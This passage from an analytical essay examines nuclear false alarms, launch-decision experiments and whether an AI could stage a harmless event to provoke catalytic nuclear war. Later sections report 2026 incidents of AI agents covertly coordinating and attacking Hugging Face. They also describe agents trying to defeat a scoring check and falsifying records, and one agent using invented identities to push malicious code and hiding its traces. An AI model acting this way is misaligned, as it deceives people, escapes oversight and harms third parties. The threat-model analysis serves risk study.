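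Borger (2021), in *15 minutes to save the world*, described going through a simulated nuclear attack for the Guardian. He sat in a virtual Oval Office until a siren sounded and an officer took him to a bunker. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die. A general warned that the country would lose all its land-based missiles unless he decided how to respond before the clock reached zero. By then he had 12 minutes and 44 seconds left.

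A military aide gave him three options:

- a limited strike on Russian nuclear forces, killing 5 to 15 million people
- a full-scale strike on those forces, killing 10 to 25 million
- a strike that also targeted Russian leaders and war industry, killing 30 to 45 million

Participants could decline all three options, but nobody offered them that choice. When Borger asked whether a cyberattack might have caused the warning, his aides could not rule it out. He ordered retaliation only after the first missiles had landed and someone had confirmed that the attack was real.

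Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond". *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's introduction to an interview with Weiner, gives a lower share, two-thirds, and adds that people launched even when warned of a possible false alarm. The two accounts may cover different groups of participants, and neither gives the number of people tested. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, but no peer-reviewed paper seems to have settled the figure.

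The scenario is much closer to the simulated mass attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 than to the Norwegian rocket, so the two-thirds figure does not suit a single ambiguous object. Using two-thirds in the crisis column of the first table would raise the risk from 1 in 400 to 1 in 30, but that assumes leaders react to one rocket as they would to 299. No published experiment seems to have tested the decision about one rocket.

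The list of options may also have influenced the result. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reported in August 2025 that, in a later survey experiment by Weiner, more people declined to launch when they saw an explicit option not to. Many of those who switched would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that they had wanted a way out but had not thought to ask for one. Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, cites a paper by Weiner's team on how lists of options affect nuclear decisions as an unpublished manuscript.

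A larger study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), points the same way. The psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. Respondents first chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. They then saw both strikes side by side. Some who had rejected nuclear use now chose the smaller strike, which looked better beside the larger one. But respondents were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, with no warning of attack and no time limit, so the study is evidence about how people compare options rather than about false alarms.

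Unlike a president, these volunteers knew that nobody would die, and Weiner thought that some picked an option just to get the experience over with. A president would also have advisers, though perhaps not at once. But presidents may not be much better prepared. The researchers found no evidence that any except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. The simulation also has little bearing on Russia, where at least two of the three briefcase holders must reportedly approve a launch.

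The experiments are still good evidence that time pressure and a list of options containing only strikes can push people towards launching, but they cannot provide the percentage needed for the risk models.

### What the near misses can and cannot prove

No misread event has led to a nuclear launch, so every figure for the chance of one is a judgement. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended before anyone asked a president to decide, so they provide evidence about how mistakes are detected but not about whether a leader would launch. The Norwegian rocket may have tested that decision once.

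Years of peace set only a loose upper limit on the yearly risk of war. If that risk is u, the chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without a war is (1 − u)³⁷. Barrett and colleagues found that this chance falls to 5 per cent when u is about 8 per cent. Any higher value would make the peaceful record very surprising. Extending the period to 2026 lowers the limit only to about 6 per cent. A yearly risk of 1 per cent and one of 1 in 100,000 would both make 51 years of peace likely.

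The record of false alarms is also incomplete. NORAD stopped publishing its rates in the mid-1980s, and the Soviet Union and Russia never released a comparable count. In his list for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Phillips suspects that many American incidents remain unknown because the people involved wanted to avoid blame. The known cases are not a random sample. Newspapers reported the alarm of November 1979, and Yeltsin told the press about his nuclear briefcase. An alarm that a crew resolved quickly and never reported would be missing from the record, whether it was trivial or very dangerous.

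Discovering hidden cases would hardly change the upper limit on the yearly risk, because the number of years without a war would be the same. Serious alarms would turn out to be more common, but each would look less likely to cause a war. Suppose leaders had faced five serious alarms and fired at none. By the same 5 per cent test, the chance of launch per alarm could still be as high as 45 per cent. If researchers then discovered another 95 that had ended safely, serious alarms would be twenty times as common, but the upper limit on the chance of launch per alarm would fall to about 3 per cent.

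That calculation treats all the alarms as alike, but they were not. A hundred safe outcomes in calm years would be weak evidence of how a leader would respond during a crisis like that of 1962. Historians can partly compensate by studying individual cases closely. *Historical Case Study*, a chapter in a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory volume on nuclear risk, recommends this because there are too few close calls for standard statistics. A historian can establish who received a warning, what evidence they had and how many more steps a launch would have required.

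## Whether an AI could arrange such an event

Nobody planned the events of 1956, 1962 and 1995, and none of them led to nuclear use. The argument that an AI could arrange a similar event on purpose has four premises:

1. Officers and leaders have mistaken harmless events for signs of an attack.
2. A third party could cause such an event deliberately.
3. An AI could do this by acting through people and institutions that do not know its purpose.
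4. Officers and leaders are more likely to make the mistake during a crisis.

If all four are true, an AI could raise the risk of nuclear war between two states without owning weapons or breaking into a warning system. This does not mean an AI could start a war whenever it chose, because the alarm would still have to remain unresolved until a leader had to decide, and the leader would then have to fire. The argument also does not show whether any AI would want a war.

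### Catalytic war from Kahn to Johnson

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, made the idea of catalytic war well known in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which discussed it as one of several ways the superpowers might end up fighting. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances. In Cold War discussions, the catalyst was usually a smaller state with something to gain from the war.

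Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made such a plan more feasible, although many people had considered it unworkable. A non-state group that wants a nuclear catastrophe may now find it easier to provoke one between two nuclear powers than to obtain a bomb.

Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy West Point, opens with an incident from 2016. A website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister believed the report and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli Defence Ministry then said the story was fictitious. The incident shows that one false report can draw a public threat from a senior minister. It is much weaker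 evidence that a false report could lead to nuclear use, because tweeting a threat is a much smaller step than ordering a launch.

Johnson is mainly concerned with people who use new technology to provoke a war. The argument above is harder to defend because it is about an AI that does so for its own purposes. A terrorist group already has a motive and members who can act in the physical world, and an AI may have neither.

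Much other work on AI and nuclear war concerns military uses of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments might delegate launch decisions to AI as they have less time to decide. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses AI that could help a state locate its enemy's missiles and submarines, which would weaken deterrence. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) counts catalytic war, in the form of third-party escalation of a conventional conflict, among the risks to nuclear stability, and an article in War on the Rocks connects catalytic war with disinformation and shorter decision times. But no published study seems to examine an AI that arranges a real, harmless event to provoke a war.

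### What RAND concluded about AI and nuclear war

RAND published a related study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. It considered three routes to nuclear use, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025): a government might put AI into its nuclear decision chain, an AI might deceive the decision-makers, or an AI might take control without permission.

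The researchers divided deception into "soft" and "hard" forms. Soft deception might use messages about an adversary to persuade leaders to strike, while hard deception might use manipulated technical data or signals. A benign event affects leaders in a similar way to hard deception, but the data would be genuine.

RAND found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, gives the main reason in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, he writes, some people would probably survive, though he still calls such a war cataclysmic. The finding is therefore mostly about how many people nuclear weapons can kill, and is little evidence that an AI could not get someone to use them.

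Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and a way to keep running without human help. An AI that arranged a misread event would not need extinction as an objective or control of any nuclear weapons, because people would make the decision and fire. It would still have to persuade people and hide its purpose. It would need to keep running without human help only if it wanted something after the war.

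### A real event compared with a break-in or a forgery

Arranging a real event differs from breaking into a warning system or forging evidence, mainly in what officers would find when they checked.

| | Real harmless event | Break-in | Forged evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is false | Only the interpretation | The data on the screens | The report or message |
| Access to secret military systems | Not needed | Needed | Usually not needed |
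| Effect of checking a second sensor | May confirm a real object | Should find nothing | Should find nothing |
| What would expose it | Who launched the object, why, and where it is going | Raw sensor data | The supposed source |
| Closest example | Norwegian rocket, 1995 (accident) | Test data on NORAD's screens, 1979 (accident) | Report of an Israeli threat, 2016 |

A real event requires no intrusion, so the strongest computer security in the world would not prevent it.

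But the person or AI behind a real event has no control over how radar crews, duty officers and leaders interpret it. A single rocket would also look much smaller than the massive attack simulated by the test data in 1979. In 1983, Petrov dismissed reports of several missiles partly because he expected a real attack to be much bigger.

The numbers in the previous section are invented, but they give an idea of how much the outcome would depend on other people. In the crisis column, a serious event had a 0.25 chance of staying unresolved, and leaders then had a 0.05 chance of launching. Even an event that senior officers took for a possible attack would therefore cause a war only about 1 time in 80, and most harmless events never alarm senior officers at all. Under almost any reasonable values, the usual outcome is a false alarm that officers explain.

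### How well the three cases support the premises

The Norwegian rocket clearly supports the premise that people misread harmless events, since the alarm reached at least the command of the Russian radar forces. The other two cases support it less well. In 1962 Soviet fighters chased a plane that their officers probably recognised as a U-2, and it was an American official who feared that Moscow would take the flight for a prelude to attack. In 1956 American leaders worried about Soviet intentions, but mainly because of Bulganin's letters. The harmless explanations for the four reports came later and are partly wrong. All three cases show officials reacting to ambiguous events, but none contains good evidence that a leader was about to use nuclear weapons.

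The 1995 incident is almost the only evidence that a third party could cause such an event deliberately. Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket for peaceful reasons and set off an alarm in Russia, showing that a civilian organisation had the means. But the alarm also required Russian officials to lose or overlook the notice of the launch, which the launch team could not influence. Four years later, Russian forces tracked another rocket from Andøya, probably of the same type, and called it harmless.

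The 2013 Silver Sparrow launch is perhaps the closest thing to a test of this premise. It involved an unfamiliar missile, launched with poor notice during a crisis, yet nobody has reported a nuclear alert. The missile was not flying towards Russia, but the case still suggests that an outsider could hardly have predicted the 1995 alarm.

The 1956 and 1962 cases offer almost no evidence that a third party could deliberately cause such an event. The 1956 alarms grew out of a war among several states, and Maultsby's flight involved no third party.

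The cases show that people can take part in a dangerous event without realising it. The scientists at Andøya wanted to study charged particles. The ground crews at Galena followed a standard procedure when they loaded nuclear missiles onto aircraft, days before anyone knew that the aircraft would go looking for a lost pilot. Each group had good reasons for what it did, and nobody had to deceive them. Because there was no hidden purpose, the cases don't show whether someone could act through people who did not know the purpose. Steering such people towards an alarm deliberately would be much harder, because the danger came from how their separate actions happened to combine.

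An alarm can happen without a crisis, as it did in 1995, when Russia was fighting in Chechnya but had no serious confrontation with the United States. In 1962 the crisis mattered a great deal, because it led to the fighters carrying nuclear weapons and made any intrusion look more threatening. The main support for this premise is the odds calculation in the first section, where the same radar track is far more convincing when an attack already seems likely.

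Crises can also make leaders more careful, as the Joint Chiefs were in early November 1956 and McNamara was when he halted U-2 flights in 1962. For the premise to hold, a crisis must make leaders expect an attack on their own country, and the tension over Syria in 2013 hardly did that for Russia. The premise therefore seems right for a severe confrontation between two states that might fight each other, but weaker for international tension in general.

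### What AI agents did without permission in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 provide better evidence on whether an AI can act through others. Both involved AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

In the first incident, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.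 About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were quite good at getting other agents to work for them. One became a coordinator, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks. Some agreed because they thought the results would help the others. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in.

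Most of these helpers, however, knew they were joining an attack. METR found that agents recognised it as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined anyway. In a sample of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score their work. They were also instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, so they needed little persuading. A human engineer or official has different interests and may want to know who is asking.

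The agents were also wrong about the system they were trying to fool. They had found the answers within hours by reconstructing how the test generated its hidden data, but they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. An AI that wanted to mislead a warning system would have even more trouble predicting how the system would respond, since the procedures are secret and even specialists disagree about what Russian officers would do.

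For METR's account, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse records that were far too long to read. They warn that this may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

In the second incident, agents tried to manipulate people directly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

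In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another person who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

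Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to finish its task. An AI could therefore cause harm through other people without being hostile to them. But the conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not succeed within the rules. It is also unclear when the agent understood that its targets were real.

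Together, the incidents make it plausible that an AI could recruit other AI agents on a large scale and would try to deceive people. They are weaker evidence that it could deceive the right people for long enough, because the maintainer only had to approve a piece of code, while a rocket launch requires many people to cooperate for months. Neither incident suggests that an agent wanted to provoke a state. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to do worse harm in other circumstances.

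### Obstacles

An AI that runs on computers needs physical resources to cause a physical event. The Black Brant had four motors, and its launch required an equipped range and scientists from two countries. In July 2026 the agents worked with messages, stolen credentials and code, and neither METR nor AISI describes them building or moving physical objects. An AI with money could perhaps hire people to do that work, but it would then depend on them, and companies and banks would keep records of the transactions.

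Governments also control who may launch large rockets. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for authorising and supervising private activities in space, so at least one government has normally approved a company's launch. That government, or the launch operator, may then notify other states. Notices can fail, as Norway's did, and the existing agreements leave gaps, but an AI could not count on officials in another country losing a message. To make sure they lost it, the AI would have to tamper with government communications, and it would then lose the main advantage of using a real event.

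It would also need many human collaborators. Suppose that 20 people have to approve or carry out some part of a project, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of noticing nothing wrong. If their judgements are independent, the chance that none of them notices is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. The calculation is unfair to the argument in one respect, because a completely ordinary project would contain nothing suspicious to notice. Nobody at Andøya had any reason to object to the rocket in 1995. But an ordinary project usually comes with ordinary paperwork, publicity and notices, all of which help a radar crew to recognise it. The event would have to look normal to everyone involved in it and alarming to a crew in another country. That happened in 1995 because information went missing between the two groups, and the people who arranged the launch had not planned it.

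The most serious obstacle is probably the need for a crisis. A false alarm in a calm year is very unlikely to end in nuclear use, so the event would have to happen during an existing confrontation. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, such crises are rare and last a month at most. Most large launches take much longer than that to prepare, and a government worried about a misunderstanding can postpone them. An AI might try to create the crisis itself, but bringing two nuclear powers to the edge of war would be far harder than staging a harmless event.

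The AI's attempt would by far be most likely to fail, and investigators could then examine the launch site, payload, payments and witnesses. They would be a threat to the AI only in that case, because no inquiry could finish in the ten minutes or so a leader might have to decide. The investigators of 2026 could reconstruct much of what the agents had done from the agents' own records, although about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small falsifications by the agents. An AI outside a company's control might leave less complete records, but it would still have trouble removing the physical evidence.

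Finally, a nuclear war would endanger the AI itself. It would need electricity, cooling, communications and replacement parts, along with people to maintain them. RAND's researchers thought the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died, and The Sociable points out that this applies to nuclear war as well as a pandemic. An AI that wanted to achieve almost anything in the years after a nuclear war would therefore have a strong reason to avoid one.

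That reason is not a reliable safeguard. An AI might misjudge how far a war would spread, or have a goal it could achieve before the damage affected it. The Hugging Face agents also sometimes sacrificed their own chances for a shared aim. In one case, according to METR, another agent told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to go ahead. But an agent that gives up one run of a test loses very little, because other copies of the model keep running. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI would accept the destruction of the computers on which all its copies run.

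### Why many attempts add less than they seem to

One reply to these obstacles is that an AI might try many times. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, were 1 per cent, 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The 1 per cent figure is invented and probably generous. By this calculation, even a poor plan looks dangerous if someone repeats it often enough.

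The formula assumes that nobody learns from a failure. But after an alarm, officers investigate the cause, governments change their procedures and crews remember what the track looked like. Suppose each failed attempt halves the next one's chance of success. The chances are then 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on. Their sum never exceeds 2 per cent, so the chance that any attempt succeeds stays below 2 per cent, however many there are.

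Investigators may also discover the plan and end it. If there is a probability d that this happens after each failure, the chance of eventual success is at most

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p still at 1 per cent and d at 30 per cent, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.307, or about 3.3 per cent. Again, allowing unlimited attempts makes little difference.

The value of p is also unknown. Suppose the method is equally likely to work 1 per cent of the time or never. The average value of p is then 0.5 per cent, and putting that into the original formula gives 39 per cent for 100 attempts. The correct answer is about 32 per cent, half the 63 per cent for a method that works 1 per cent of the time, because repeating a useless method achieves nothing.

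Defenders do not always learn quickly. Other agents at OpenAI had used the software store for unauthorised messages before the ExploitGym agents did. On 4 July 2026, agents overloaded the store and caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused several tests, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access and moved to a clean copy of the store, which erased the old messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating through the store again. By 13 July, some had obtained administrator access to the new copy too.

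Attackers can also learn from one attempt to the next. In the British incident, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If p rises after each failure instead of falling, the formula gives too low a figure.

Rapid learning of this kind is much more likely in software, where agents can try something thousands of times a day, than with physical events that take months to prepare and happen in public. The limited record of nuclear warnings also suggests that officers learn. NORAD's staff handled the second faulty-chip alarm of June 1980 without the threat assessment conference they had called for the first, and Russian forces treated the Norwegian launch of 1999 as routine.
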